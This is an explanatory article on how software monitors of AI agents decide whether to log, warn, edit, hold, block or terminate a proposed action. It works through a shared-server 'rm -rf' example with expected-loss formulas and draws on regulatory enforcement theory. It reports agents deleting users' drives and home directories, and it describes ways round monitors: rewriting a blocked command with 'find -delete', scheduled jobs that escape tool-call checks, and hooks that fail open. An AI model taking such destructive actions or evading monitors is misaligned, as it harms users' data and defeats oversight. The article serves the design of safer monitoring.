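# When an AI agent monitor should warn, edit or block an action

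## What a monitor can do with a proposed action

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by using software tools to take actions such as reading and writing files, querying databases, sending email or running commands on a computer. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the use of outside tools is the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own, and an agent also carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one. A mistaken command can therefore take effect before anyone has read it, so many developers put a monitor between the agent and its tools. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that inspects each proposed action before it runs and chooses a response, which can range from logging the action to ending the agent's work.

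Regulators have long faced the same choice between advice, correction and prohibition when firms break rules. Research on how they choose offers ideas about when a mild response is enough. It includes work on the enforcement pyramid, which orders responses from persuasion, used often, to incapacitation, used rarely.

### The agent loop and the monitor's place in it

Agents work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, called the harness, sends the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a shell and the command to run in it. The harness runs the call, adds the output to the text the model has already seen, and queries the model again, repeating this until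 the model answers without requesting a tool. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The model produces text that describes an action, and the harness carries the action out, so other software can step in before it runs. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes hooks, which are small programs that developers attach to the harness to intercept, modify or block an action at this point. The harness then returns the result to the agent, and it returns a refusal in the same way as ordinary output such as a directory listing.

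A hook can apply a few fixed rules or pass the call to a second model. *Safety Sentry* (2026) presents a model that labels each proposed action "execute", "ask" or "refuse". The monitor in *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) checks a whole plan before any of it runs, because reading a sensitive file and sending data to an outside address may each look reasonable alone but amount to a leak together.

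A monitor can check only what passes through the point where it is installed. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can reach the outside world and compares them with eight common designs, including one with no monitor. By their analysis, five of the paths escape every design except monitoring in the kernel, the core of the operating system. One of these is a job that the agent hands to a scheduler. A monitor on tool calls might check the call that schedules a cleanup script for midnight, but it would not check the deletions when the script runs. Kernel monitoring catches nearly everything, but its records lack the content of the agent's requests.

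### Six responses to one command

Suppose a research group shares a server whose disk is almost full, and one member asks an agent to free 200 gigabytes. The agent lists the largest directories and finds `/data/shared/render_cache`, which holds 310 gigabytes. It assumes the directory is a cache, meaning files that programs can regenerate, and proposes `rm -rf /data/shared/render_cache`, which deletes the directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The monitor can't tell from the directory's name whether it is a cache or holds the only copy of a colleague's results.

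The case is invented, but similar mistakes have happened. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* describes how Google's coding agent misread a request to clear a cache and deleted a developer's entire drive. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer reported that an OpenAI agent deleted most of the files in his home directory during a cleanup task. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who investigated a handful of such deletions. Sottiaux found that they most commonly occurred when users ran the agent with full access and no sandbox (a restricted environment), and the model deleted the home directory by mistake while trying to set up a temporary directory.

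The monitor on the shared server has six responses available, here in rough order of severity.

| Response | Who decides | Does the action run? | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The agent | Yes, as proposed | Nothing |
| Warning | The agent, or a person who reads the warning | Yes, unless the reader drops or changes it in time | The monitor's concern, if the warning goes to the agent |
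| Edit | The monitor | Yes, in altered form | The result, and the change itself if the monitor adds a note |
| Hold | A person | Only after approval | The outcome of the person's decision |
| Block | The monitor | No | That the monitor refused, usually with a reason |
| Termination | The monitor | No, and the agent takes no further actions | Nothing, unless someone resumes the run |

If the monitor only logs the command, the command still deletes the directory. The administrator can use the log to reconstruct what happened, but not to recover the data. Logging is also useful for measurement. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports tests in which the researchers ran their rule checks on unguarded agents to record violations without rejecting any calls.

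A warning might tell the agent that two other users changed files in the directory this morning. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a hook can attach a note to a call that it allows, but the model receives the note with the tool's result, after the directory has been deleted. Such a note can still improve the agent's next decision. To warn the agent before this deletion, the monitor has to return the call once without executing it, then let it through if the agent proposes it again. A hook can also address its warning to the user. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reflection" for feedback that the monitor gives the agent so that it can correct its course, without blocking the action. Developers use the word "warn" loosely, however. In *ElephantBroker* (2026), which describes a software layer for running agents, a "warn" verdict means that the system flags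 an action as suspicious, allows it and logs it, which is close to plain logging.

A monitor can edit an action before it runs. A Claude Code hook does this by returning new arguments for the tool, which the harness uses in place of the originals. The monitor on the shared server could change the deletion into a move to a holding directory, from which an administrator could restore the files. But moving files within the same disk frees no space. An agent that didn't know about the edit would see that its command had succeeded but the disk was as full as before, and it might look for something else to delete. Claude Code writes a hook's reason for allowing a call only to a debugging log, so a developer who wants the agent to know about the edit has to send it a separate note.

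Under a hold, the user would see the command and be asked whether to delete 310 gigabytes from a shared directory. The approval step in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* works this way, pausing the run until a person approves or rejects the call. Holds are common in industry, and the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 production systems with some form of approval during a run. If nobody is at the keyboard, Claude Code can in some configurations save the session and resume it later at the same call. In unattended runs where no one can answer, it can also deny the call, which turns the hold into a block. *ElephantBroker* includes a variant that holds an action until the agent supplies evidence, which here might be proof that some program can rebuild the files.

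A block stops the command and leaves the agent running. In a very similar example from Anthropic, a short script searches each proposed shell command for `rm -rf`, finds it in an attempt to delete a build directory, denies the call and shows the agent the reason. Anthropic reports that after a denial, its model typically tries a different approach or says that it could not proceed. On the shared server, the agent might choose another directory, or it might empty the same one using `find` with the `-delete` option, which the script would miss because the command doesn't contain `rm -rf`. Blocking often involves more than fixed rules. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a model reviews calls in place of the user.

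Termination ends the run with the disk still full and any half-finished work left as it is. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a check on a tool call can either reject that one call with a message to the agent or raise an error that halts the whole run. A Claude Code hook can also stop the run, which overrides any other decision the hook returns. The user sees the explanation, but the model sees it only if the conversation later continues.

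The order of severity is only approximate. When their checks disagree, Kachuee and colleagues apply the most restrictive verdict, ranking a block above a request for confirmation, and that above feedback to the agent. Claude Code uses a similar ranking when hooks disagree. Neither ranking includes edits. One could argue that an edit is harsher than a hold, since it overrides the agent without consulting anyone. Edits come before holds here because some version of the action still runs and the work continues without a pause.

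### Sending an action back and rewriting it

When part of an action is unacceptable, a monitor can refuse the action and ask the agent for a better one. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's interface, the guard returns a short explanation with each refusal, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state. OpenAI gives a sample check that rejects a tool call if its arguments contain the prefix of a secret key, with the message "Remove secrets before calling this tool." These responses are meant to help get the work done, but they are still blocks because the refused action does not run and the agent writes the replacement.

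In an edit, the monitor writes the replacement and the harness runs it immediately. On the shared server, a monitor that blocks for revision might tell the agent to check who last used the files. The agent could find some recent results among the old ones and propose to delete only the old ones. An editing monitor would have to write that narrower command itself, and would need to know enough about the files to get it right. The agent usually knows more about the task than the monitor does, and the monitor can check the agent's second attempt, whereas an edit may go unchecked. But revision takes at least one more pass through the loop, and the second proposal may be no better than the first. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) limits the number of attempts. Once the agent has used them up, the guard blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

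Blocking for revision also resembles a warning that arrives before the action runs, since both return the call to the agent with an explanation. They differ when the agent proposes exactly the same command again. A monitor that issued a warning lets the command run, because the decision belongs to the agent, while a monitor that blocked the command refuses it again unless the agent has supplied new information that changes the monitor's judgment.

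People can edit actions too. The approval survey describes an interface in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, that lets a user approve a call, reject it or change its arguments before it runs. This counts as a hold, because the run waits for a person, who makes the change.

### False positives and false negatives

Every monitor makes two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is an acceptable action that the monitor treats as harmful. If the directory on the shared server really is a cache and the monitor blocks its deletion, the disk stays full for no reason. A false negative is a harmful action that the monitor allows. If the directory holds the only copy of the colleague's results and the monitor allows the deletion, she loses them. Hossain and colleagues call these mistakes "overblocking" and "unsafe-allow". Overblocking, as they use the term, includes any response to a safe plan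 other than allowing it, such as an unnecessary refusal or an unnecessary question to the user.

Some false negatives occur because the monitor fails to return a decision. If a Claude Code hook crashes or times out, by default the call usually continues to the ordinary permission checks, as if the hook had raised no objection. Anthropic warns that a mistyped file path is enough to cause this, and offers a setting that blocks the call when the hook fails.

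Recognizing a harmful action is also a separate skill from choosing the right response to it. On 128 synthetic test plans, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built separated safe from unsafe plans well, with an F1 score of 0.949. (F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of unsafe plans caught, and 1 is perfect.) The monitor could allow a plan, return it for revision, ask a person or block it, but it chose the intended response in only 64% of cases. A version that used only rules detected unsafe plans equally well and chose the intended response in 37% of cases.

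Detection fell to an F1 of 0.591 on AgentHarm, a set of 352 cases in which harmful and harmless tasks often use the same tools. Hossain and colleagues attribute the drop to plans that showed no sign of the harmful intent. The disk-space case is similarly difficult, since the command `rm -rf /data/shared/render_cache` is the same whether the directory holds disposable files or a colleague's only copy. A monitor that reads only the command has to respond to both cases the same way, but checking who owns the files and when they last changed would give it some basis for telling them apart.

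## Choosing a response by the cost of each mistake

A monitor may have to respond to a command that deletes `/data/shared/render_cache` without being able to determine whether the directory is disposable. One method is to estimate the expected loss of each response, which is the harm and wasted work it would cause on average, and choose the response with the lowest. To calculate this, a developer needs the probability that the action is harmful and a figure for the loss from each kind of mistake. Both are hard to estimate, but even rough numbers show when a warning, an edit or a block has the lowest expected loss, and which estimates matter most.

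### The expected loss of each response

Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, and H the harm it does if so. All losses must be measured in the same unit, here minutes of someone's work. Suppose the server has a nightly backup from which the colleague could restore her results in 20 minutes. Then H is 20, and the expected loss from allowing the action is pH.

The loss from a warning depends on the heed rate, h, the share of harmful actions that the agent drops or repairs after a warning. The remaining share, 1 − h, still does harm. A warning also adds a fixed loss, w, because the agent has to reconsider even when nothing is wrong. If a warning never leads the agent to drop a good action, the expected loss is p(1 − h)H + w.

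An edit removes a share e of the harm, but it causes a loss d if the original action was fine. For instance, moving the directory instead of deleting it leaves the disk full. The edit's expected loss is p(1 − e)H + (1 − p)d. A block prevents the harm but causes a loss B if the original action was fine, so its expected loss is (1 − p)B.

The table uses the invented values h = 0.6, w = 1, e = 0.9, d = 3 and B = 10. The last two columns give the expected loss in minutes when the monitor estimates a 10% chance of harm.

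| Response | Expected loss | With H = 20 | p = 0.1, H = 20 | p = 0.1, H = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | pH | 20p | 2.0 | 100 |
| Warn | p(1 − h)H + w | 8p + 1 | 1.8 | 41 |
| Edit | p(1 − e)H + (1 − p)d | 3 − p | 2.9 | 12.7 |
| Block | (1 − p)B | 10 − 10p | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Each expected loss is a straight line in p, and the best response changes where two lines cross. Allowing and warning have the same expected loss when pH = p(1 − h)H + w, which gives p = w/(hH), or 0.083 when H is 20. The lines for warning and editing cross at p = (d − w)/((e − h)H + d), or 0.222. The lines for editing and blocking cross at p = (B − d)/((1 − e)H + B − d), or 0.778. So the monitor should allow the action below 0.083, warn from there to 0.222, edit up to 0.778 and block above that.

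Blocking starts at such a high probability of harm because the edit already removes nine-tenths of the harm. Compared with the edit, the block saves only two more minutes when the action is harmful and wastes seven more when it isn't. If the monitor could only allow or block, it should block once p reaches B/(B + H), or 0.333. Adding milder responses to a monitor therefore makes blocking rarer, even if the actions stay the same. *PRISM* (2026), which concerns agents that offer help without being asked, derives a similar two-option threshold from how bad it is to make an unwanted offer and how bad it is to miss a chance to help.

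### What moves the thresholds

Now suppose there is no backup, and the colleague would need about 17 hours to redo her work. That makes H 1000, which lowers every threshold.

| Case | Warn from | Edit from | Block from |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 20, h = 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.222 | 0.778 |
| H = 1000, h = 0.6 | 0.0017 | 0.0066 | 0.065 |
| H = 20, h = 0.05 | Never | 0.143 | 0.778 |

When H is 1000, the monitor should block even some actions that are more than 90% likely to be fine, although many of its blocks will then stop good actions. A warning is the best response in only a very narrow range of cases, because an agent that ignores 40% of warnings leaves an average of 400 minutes of harm per bad action. Warnings suit mistakes that would do little harm or are so unlikely that a stronger response isn't justified.

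In the last row, the server has a backup again, but the agent heeds only one warning in twenty. A warning now costs 19p + 1, which is never less than the 20p of allowing the action, so the monitor should switch directly from allowing to editing at p = 0.143. With these costs, a warning is worth using at some probability only if the heed rate h is greater than we/d + w/H, which is 0.35 here. Even when H is very large, h must still exceed about 0.30. Developers therefore have to measure the heed rate to decide whether to build warnings at all.

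The formula for blocking underestimates the expected loss because it assumes that a block always prevents the harm. An agent that can't run `rm -rf` may empty the directory with `find` instead. If a share r of the harm still occurs after a block, the expected loss becomes prH + (1 − p)B. With r at 0.05, the threshold for blocking rises from 0.778 to 0.875 when H is 20, and from 0.065 to 0.123 when H is 1000. At r = 0.1, a block leaves as much harm as an edit and causes a larger loss when the action is good, so it is never the better choice. A fair comparison has to measure both r and e at the end of the run, because an agent whose disk is still full after an edit may also go on to delete something.

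The same comparison can include a hold, where a person judges the action. Suppose the person needs five minutes, approves every good action and lets through 4% of harmful ones, a share that Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, also assume for human approval. The expected loss is then 0.04pH + 5. When H is 20, a hold never has the lowest expected loss, since an edit's is at most three minutes. When H is 1000, it does for p between about 0.035 and 0.1, because an edit risks too much harm and a block is too likely to stop a good action.

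Zhang and colleagues use nearly the same calculation to choose among running an action directly, verifying it, trying it in a sandbox and asking a person. For each response, they multiply the probability of failure by the severity of its consequences and by the share of harm the response would not prevent, then add penalties for computation and for interrupting someone. Unlike the formulas above, theirs adds the same penalty for an intervention whether the action was good or bad. They tested it on simulated tasks of 20 actions each. A monitor that ranked actions by the probability of failure alone left at least one serious failure in 14.75% of tasks. Their method reduced this to 7.02% with the same responses available and the same amount of computation.

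A simpler rule did slightly better, leaving serious failures in 5.82% of tasks. It ranked actions by probability times consequence and gave the riskiest ones the strongest response available. But it sent 12.6% of actions to a person, compared with 8.7% for the full calculation. So most of the improvement came from taking harm into account, and weighing the drawbacks of each response mainly saved people's time. The simulation relies on assumptions about how well each response works, so it can compare rules but can't predict how much harm a real monitor would prevent.

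Leaving every action alone sometimes has the lowest cost. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors that raise an alarm when a robot seems likely to fail. In its main tests, where the robots' control models were already strong, no monitor's confidence interval showed a lower cost than never intervening. Five of the eight combinations of monitor and intervention had thresholds that produced no alarms on the test data. Attaching a different intervention to the same alarm could improve the outcome, as the formulas above predict, but not by enough to show a lower cost than never intervening.

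### Irreversible actions

H is 20 for the server with a backup and 1000 for the server without one, only because no one can undo the second deletion. When recovery might fail, H is roughly the loss from having to recover plus the chance that recovery fails times the loss if it does. If the backup is unusable one time in twenty, H is 20 + 0.05 × 1000, or 70. The monitor should then warn from 0.024, edit from 0.083 and block from 0.5. A small chance of permanent loss moves the thresholds much further than a somewhat slower restore would.

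In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into five classes by how well someone can recover from them. They suggest that an agent may take actions with no effect, such as reading a file, on its own, and may take fully restorable ones if it then notifies the user. For actions that someone can make up for at a known, limited cost, the agent should ask or draw on a budget approved in advance. If recovery needs a person or an open-ended effort, it should ask every time. It should never take an irreversible action without explicit authorization. These policies don't use p. In the model's terms, they treat H as so large for irreversible actions that any realistic probability of harm is above the threshold.

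They applied the classes to 536 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. They labeled 62.1% of the tools as having no effect and 21.5% as irreversible. These draft labels may be too lenient. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with the help of an AI model, his ratings matched the draft in 75 cases and were more severe in 67. People who disagree about the class of an action will also disagree about H.

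Waghmare and Sufi count an action as restorable only if it meets three conditions: a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent or its user can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An undo command alone isn't enough. A monitor can sometimes meet the first condition by saving a copy before the action runs, which makes a risky file edit restorable and lowers H. A copy doesn't help if the agent has emailed the colleague's results to a stranger, because the stranger may remember them even after the message is deleted.

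Recovery can also cause harm. In one of their experiments, an agent edited a file, someone else then edited it, and the researchers undid the agent's edit by restoring the saved copy. This erased the other person's work every time. A procedure that merged the versions kept the later work if it was in a separate paragraph, and left the file unchanged if both edits had changed the same line. So on a busy shared server, H grows with the time before anyone notices the mistake.

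H should also include damage from later steps that build on the mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this for human review with a term that makes unreviewed errors more costly as more actions go unreviewed. The lowest-cost policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed if the expected harm of an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, and 8% if the expected harm is 80% of that cost. Without the extra term, both cases would favor no review at all. The model determines only how many actions to review, but a monitor with a useful estimate of p can also choose which ones.

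### The legal test of proportionality

Courts have long used a similar comparison to decide whether a government went too far. *Proportionality*, a glossary entry from ACA-Europe, an association of administrative courts, divides the test into three phases. A measure must be suitable for its objective, it must be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure was available, and its benefit must exceed the harm it causes.

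*The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 1990) contains a well-known statement of the test. The case was about a European ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. Drug companies and others argued that the ban was unworkable and would create a dangerous black market (in the terms used here, r was high), that information and advice would be enough to calm consumers (a warning would do), and that traders' losses would be excessive (B was too large).

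The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected all three arguments. It was not convinced that permitting only the natural hormones would prevent a black market. It accepted that labels and information could not protect health and remove barriers to trade as well as a ban could. It also considered the objectives important enough to justify even large losses for some traders. However, European lawmakers had wide discretion over farm policy, so the court would have struck down the ban only if it was "manifestly inappropriate", not merely because a better measure was available.

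Expected loss and proportionality give the same result in easy cases. A warning that the agent always ignores is unsuitable, and so is a block that it always gets around. The two methods can differ on necessity, which requires the mildest measure that achieves a fixed aim. Suppose the aim is to ensure that the colleague's files survive. With p at 0.1 and a backup in place, a warning leaves some risk and an edit leaves a little, so only a block achieves the aim and passes the test of necessity. The block then fails the last phase because it prevents two minutes of expected harm but causes nine. Without the backup, it prevents 100 minutes and still causes nine, so it passes. The result for necessity depends on how strictly the aim is defined, whereas calculating expected loss requires no fixed aim but does require a value for every outcome.

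### How NEXUS chooses among four responses

NEXUS, the monitor from Hossain and colleagues, checks a whole plan before any of it runs, using fixed rules and an estimate of risk. Each step of the plan lists its tool, arguments and required permissions, and whether it is irreversible or touches sensitive data. Nine rules check for problems such as missing permissions, irreversible actions and overspending, and rate each violation as low, medium, high or critical. Another check searches the arguments for passwords, sensitive paths and suspicious web addresses, and counts any it finds as violations.

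A small statistical model (a logistic regression) separately gives the plan a risk score between 0 and 1, based on nine features that include the number of steps, the estimated cost, and whether any step deletes something. NEXUS then checks the rows below in order and uses the first that applies. "Confirm" means the plan is held, and "revise" means it goes back to the agent for repair.

| Findings | Response |
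|---|---|
| Two or more critical violations | Block |
| One critical violation, score of at least 0.75 | Block |
| One critical violation, score below 0.75 | Confirm |
| A high-severity violation | Confirm |
| A medium-severity violation | Revise |
| Score of at least 0.70 | Confirm |
| Anything else | Allow |

If the deletion on the shared server counts as one critical violation, NEXUS either blocks it or asks a person, depending on the score. But none of the nine features records who owns the files or when they last changed.

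In this design, severity corresponds roughly to H and the score to p. But NEXUS doesn't multiply them, and it doesn't use the score when there are two critical violations. Hossain and colleagues chose this design so that the score can never override a clear signal from the rules and an operator can trace each decision to a named rule or threshold.

They also define a loss function and use it to select the two score thresholds. It sums three weighted terms: a penalty for allowing an unsafe plan, a penalty for revising, confirming or blocking a safe one, and a penalty for the response itself. That last penalty is 0 for allowing, 0.1 for revising, 0.3 for confirming and 1 for blocking. The penalty for allowing an unsafe plan is the same whether the plan deletes a scratch file or a year of research. The function also has no penalty for harm that remains after a revision or a confirmation, as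 if every agent repaired its plan and every person answered correctly.

Under this loss function, a revision always has a lower loss than a block, even for the most dangerous plan, so a monitor that minimized the loss would never block anything. The case for blocking depends on the harm that milder responses fail to prevent, which the function omits.

On the 128 synthetic plans, adding the score to the rules left detection unchanged at an F1 of 0.949 but raised the share of plans that received the intended response from 37% to 64%. The whole gain came from 35 plans that the rules alone would have sent to a person for confirmation, but that were blocked when the score was added. Blocking was the intended response for all 35, yet each change increases the loss as written, because a block carries a higher penalty than a confirmation.

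Most of the remaining errors came after NEXUS had correctly recognized a plan as unsafe. It chose the wrong response for 46 plans. By the paper's counts, it missed six of 103 unsafe plans and stopped one of 25 safe ones, which leaves 39 unsafe plans that it recognized but handled wrongly. An appendix instead attributes most of the errors to the six missed plans, but accuracy would then be close to 95%, which is inconsistent with 46 errors.

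### Why the probabilities have to be right

A monitor that compares costs multiplies each action's score by H, so its scores have to be calibrated as well as rank harmful actions above harmless ones, which is all a detector needs to do. If the scores are calibrated, about one in ten of the actions that score 0.1 should turn out to be harmful. Calibration is usually measured by expected calibration error, which groups cases by score and averages the gap between the score and the observed rate of harm.

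A monitor that ranks actions well can still choose the wrong response if its probability estimates are off. Suppose it estimates a probability of 0.05 when the true probability is 0.1, on a server with no backup, where H is 1000. It will choose an edit, with an expected loss of 12.7 minutes, when a block would have an expected loss of nine. Hossain and colleagues reduced the calibration error of their score from 0.085 to 0.013 by fitting a curve that converts raw scores into observed rates, though this result comes from only 128 cases. Even an average error of 0.013 is larger than the width of the range in which a warning is best when H is 1000, which runs from 0.0017 to 0.0066. For severe harms, a developer may do better to set the response by the type of action than by small differences in the score.

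Other monitors are less well calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares models that screen text for harmful content and finds that two of the strongest classifiers, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, give less reliable probabilities than their accuracy suggests. Even the best-calibrated model had an average error of 0.0875. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a more extreme problem in a guard that reasons before it answers, where 99.8% of the scores were at zero or one. A graded monitor built on these scores would in effect only allow or block, because no threshold could separate a warning from an edit. With false positives limited to 1%, this guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

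In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, replacing calibrated probabilities with raw scores raised the share of tasks with a serious failure by 1.2 percentage points. Halving every probability estimate raised it from 7.02% to 16.6%, and halving the effectiveness of every response raised it to 21.0%. A developer who has calibrated p but guessed at h and e may therefore have worked on the less important number.

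### Why choosing is harder than detecting

A monitor that only detects harm needs one threshold, but a monitor that chooses among four responses needs several. Where to set them depends on consequences that the action alone doesn't show, such as whether a backup exists or whether anyone is available to answer a question. The responses also fix different kinds of mistakes. Zhang and colleagues added simulated actions in which the user had left out part of what they wanted. They assumed that verification, which can't reveal what the user meant, would fix none of these mistakes and that asking the user would fix 95%. Letting the monitor ask reduced the share of tasks with a serious failure from 19.1% to 8.4%.

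Rules written in advance tend to miss intermediate cases. Hossain and colleagues wrote 200 harder plans that avoided the vocabulary of their rules. NEXUS still detected harm fairly well, with an F1 of 0.881, but chose the intended response in 43.5% of cases. It never returned a plan for revision. Of the 40 plans that called for revision, it sent 25 to a person and allowed 15. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, had an F1 of 0.956 on the same plans but chose the intended response in only 55.5% of cases.

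Newer models do better, but training a model on examples of the choice helps more than making it larger. *Safety Sentry* tests whether models choose correctly between executing, asking and refusing. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 72.7% of the time without special training. A far smaller model that the researchers trained on labeled decisions reached 91.0%, and 85.4% on an email service absent from its training data. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in learning when a particular organization wants each response.

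The right response to the same action can differ between users. *Safety Sentry* includes pairs of cases with the same task and action that differ only in a note about the user. One user might want to confirm anything irreversible, while another has already approved routine work of that kind. Accuracy for Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 72.5% without the note to 56.5% with it. The trained model, which had seen such notes in training, fell from 88.4% to 87.0%.

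## Starting with persuasion and escalating: the theory and its tests

The expected-loss formulas treat each action separately and take the heed rate as given. But a regulator usually deals with the same firm many times, and its response to one violation can change how the firm behaves afterwards. A warning that looks too weak for a single violation may be enough if the firm expects to be fined for ignoring it, while a heavy fine may make the firm less cooperative. Responsive regulation, a theory of how to choose responses over such a relationship, advises regulators to start with persuasion and escalate only when the firm doesn't cooperate.

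### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres of Yale University and John Braithwaite of the Australian National University set out the theory in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. Its best-known part is the enforcement pyramid. *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), a post on the regulation research blog Regulatory Frontlines, outlines a typical one. The regulator first explains the purpose of the rule and asks the firm to comply. If that fails, it sends warning letters or imposes civil penalties, and if those fail, it turns to criminal penalties or revokes the firm's license. The pyramid is widest at the base because regulators should use persuasion most often.

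Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, argues that a regulator should presume that dialogue comes first, however serious the offense, and depart from this only for compelling reasons. It should not decide in advance that minor offenses call for a conversation and grave ones for prosecution. Braithwaite applies the presumption even to a company that flouts safety rules at a nuclear power plant and puts thousands of lives at risk. If dialogue fails, the regulator tries a mild punishment and then harsher ones. Once the firm repairs the harm and reforms, the regulator returns to milder measures.

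Each level suits a different kind of firm. Persuasion works on firms that want to obey the law. Some firms calculate whether breaking the law is profitable, so penalties have to rise until it isn't. Others fail to comply because their managers lack the skill. Neither persuasion nor fines will give a manager the engineering knowledge to run a nuclear plant, for example. The regulator then has to remove the manager or revoke the company's license, which Braithwaite calls incapacitation. A regulator that doesn't know which kind of firm it faces can learn something from how the firm reacts at each level.

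One reason to start with persuasion is that it is cheap and often works. Braithwaite cites a study by Paternoster and Simpson that asked MBA students about their intentions to commit four types of corporate crime. Among students who held personal moral codes, the codes predicted compliance better than the threat of sanctions did, though threats mattered too. Another reason is that people accept a punishment more readily after a fair warning. An inspector might say she won't impose a penalty this time, but will have to shut down the production line if she finds the same problem again. If the manager agrees that this is reasonable, he will probably see a later shutdown as fair.

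The threat at the top of the pyramid also helps a regulator with few staff. If the regulator concentrates its penalties on firms that refuse to cooperate, it can threaten each of them credibly, and most firms will prefer to settle early by compensating victims or paying for a better compliance system. If it spread them over every offense instead, determined offenders would learn how little they risk. Braithwaite adds on his website that firms cooperate at the base partly because they know the regulator can escalate. His examples of pyramids include one from the 1980s for Australian nursing homes.

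Regulators similarly escalated and then relaxed their treatment of an oil refinery in Texas. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state counterparts label some polluters "high priority violators", which face more inspections and higher fines. The refinery had committed only low-level violations until 2011, when a closed valve that should have been open caused a leak of benzene and other compounds. Regulators made it a high priority violator, and when it had another small release in 2012, they doubled the fine because of that status. They removed the status in 2013, after the refinery made two investments in pollution control.

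*Responsive regulation (3)*, another post from Regulatory Frontlines (2020), cautions that not every escalation scheme is responsive regulation as Ayres and Braithwaite conceived it. The refinery's case involved fines and inspections more than dialogue. The evidence from the EPA is therefore a better test of the threat of escalation and the promise of release than of persuasion.

### Why a self-interested firm might cooperate

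Chester Bowles, who had worked on price controls in the United States during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms will obey any rule and 5% will always disobey. He thought the other 75% will probably obey, but only if the threat to punish the 5% is convincing. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, used game theory to explain why firms in this middle group don't exploit a lenient regulator.

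His example draws on two pollution cases in California. In one, a firm and the local agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions more than the legally required equipment would have, at a much lower cost. In the other, the two sides fought a long legal battle, after which the firm installed the smallest device the law allowed and ran it as little as possible. Scholz put rough figures on these outcomes and added two hypothetical ones in which one side takes advantage of the other. The table gives the firm's annual cost and the annual reduction in pollution, which is what the agency cares about.

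| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | $2 million, 100 tons | $4 million, 125 tons |
| Firm evades | $1 million, 50 tons | $3 million, 75 tons |

If the firm and the agency meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the agency does. The agency removes 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. So the firm evades and the agency is strict, which costs the firm $3 million and removes 75 tons. Both would have done better if the firm had complied and the agency had been flexible, because the firm would have paid $2 million and the agency would have removed 100 tons. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

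Repeated meetings can change the result if the agency plays tit-for-tat. It starts out flexible, then is strict after any round in which the firm evaded and flexible after any round in which it complied. The firm now has to consider future costs. Let δ be the weight it gives to a cost in the next round compared with the same cost today. In millions of dollars, a firm that always complies pays 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + ..., or 2/(1 − δ). A firm that always evades pays 1 in the first round and 3 in each later one, or 1 + 3δ/(1 − δ). Complying is cheaper when δ is greater than 0.5.

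| Firm's plan | Total cost if δ = 0.8 | Total cost if δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | $10.0 million | $2.9 million |
| Alternate, starting with evasion | $11.7 million | $2.4 million |
| Always evade | $13.0 million | $2.3 million |

Scholz estimates δ at about 0.8 for an average industrial company, based on a 20% cost of capital. By his figures, most firms should comply even without a sense of civic duty. A firm near bankruptcy has a much lower δ and may evade anyway.

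Forgiveness matters as much as retaliation, because a permanent blacklist removes a firm's reason to reform. Suppose a firm with δ = 0.8 evaded last year, so the agency will be strict this year. If the firm complies from now on, it pays $4 million this year and $2 million a year afterwards, for a total of $12 million. If it continues to evade, its total is $15 million. But if the agency never forgave it, complying would cost $4 million every year, for a total of $20 million, so the firm would do better to keep evading.

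Tit-for-tat also depends on the agency finding out what the firm did. Scholz models slow detection as a longer round, which lowers δ. If detection takes two years instead of one, δ falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If it takes four, δ falls to 0.41, low enough that the firm does better by evading. According to figures he cites from the early 1980s, the federal agency for workplace safety had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while the food processing and storage division of another federal agency, which had a more cooperative reputation, had one for every 77.

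Larger penalties alone may not help, because compliance depends on how much better the agency treats firms that comply. In another of Scholz's examples, firms comply if δ is above 0.67. If the agency lets cooperative firms use methods that are 10% cheaper, the threshold drops to 0.23. If it instead adds $150 to a cooperative firm's cost of about $9,400, the threshold rises to 0.92, and few firms would still find complying worthwhile. A regulator that keeps demanding more from its most cooperative firms may therefore lose their cooperation.

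The agency's incentives can also break the arrangement. If flexibility won it political support that it valued more than preventing 25 tons of pollution, it would be flexible every time, and firms would evade every time. Ayres and Braithwaite propose that outside groups, such as consumer organizations, oversee enforcement, partly to keep business from capturing regulators in this way.

### Escalation in the laboratory

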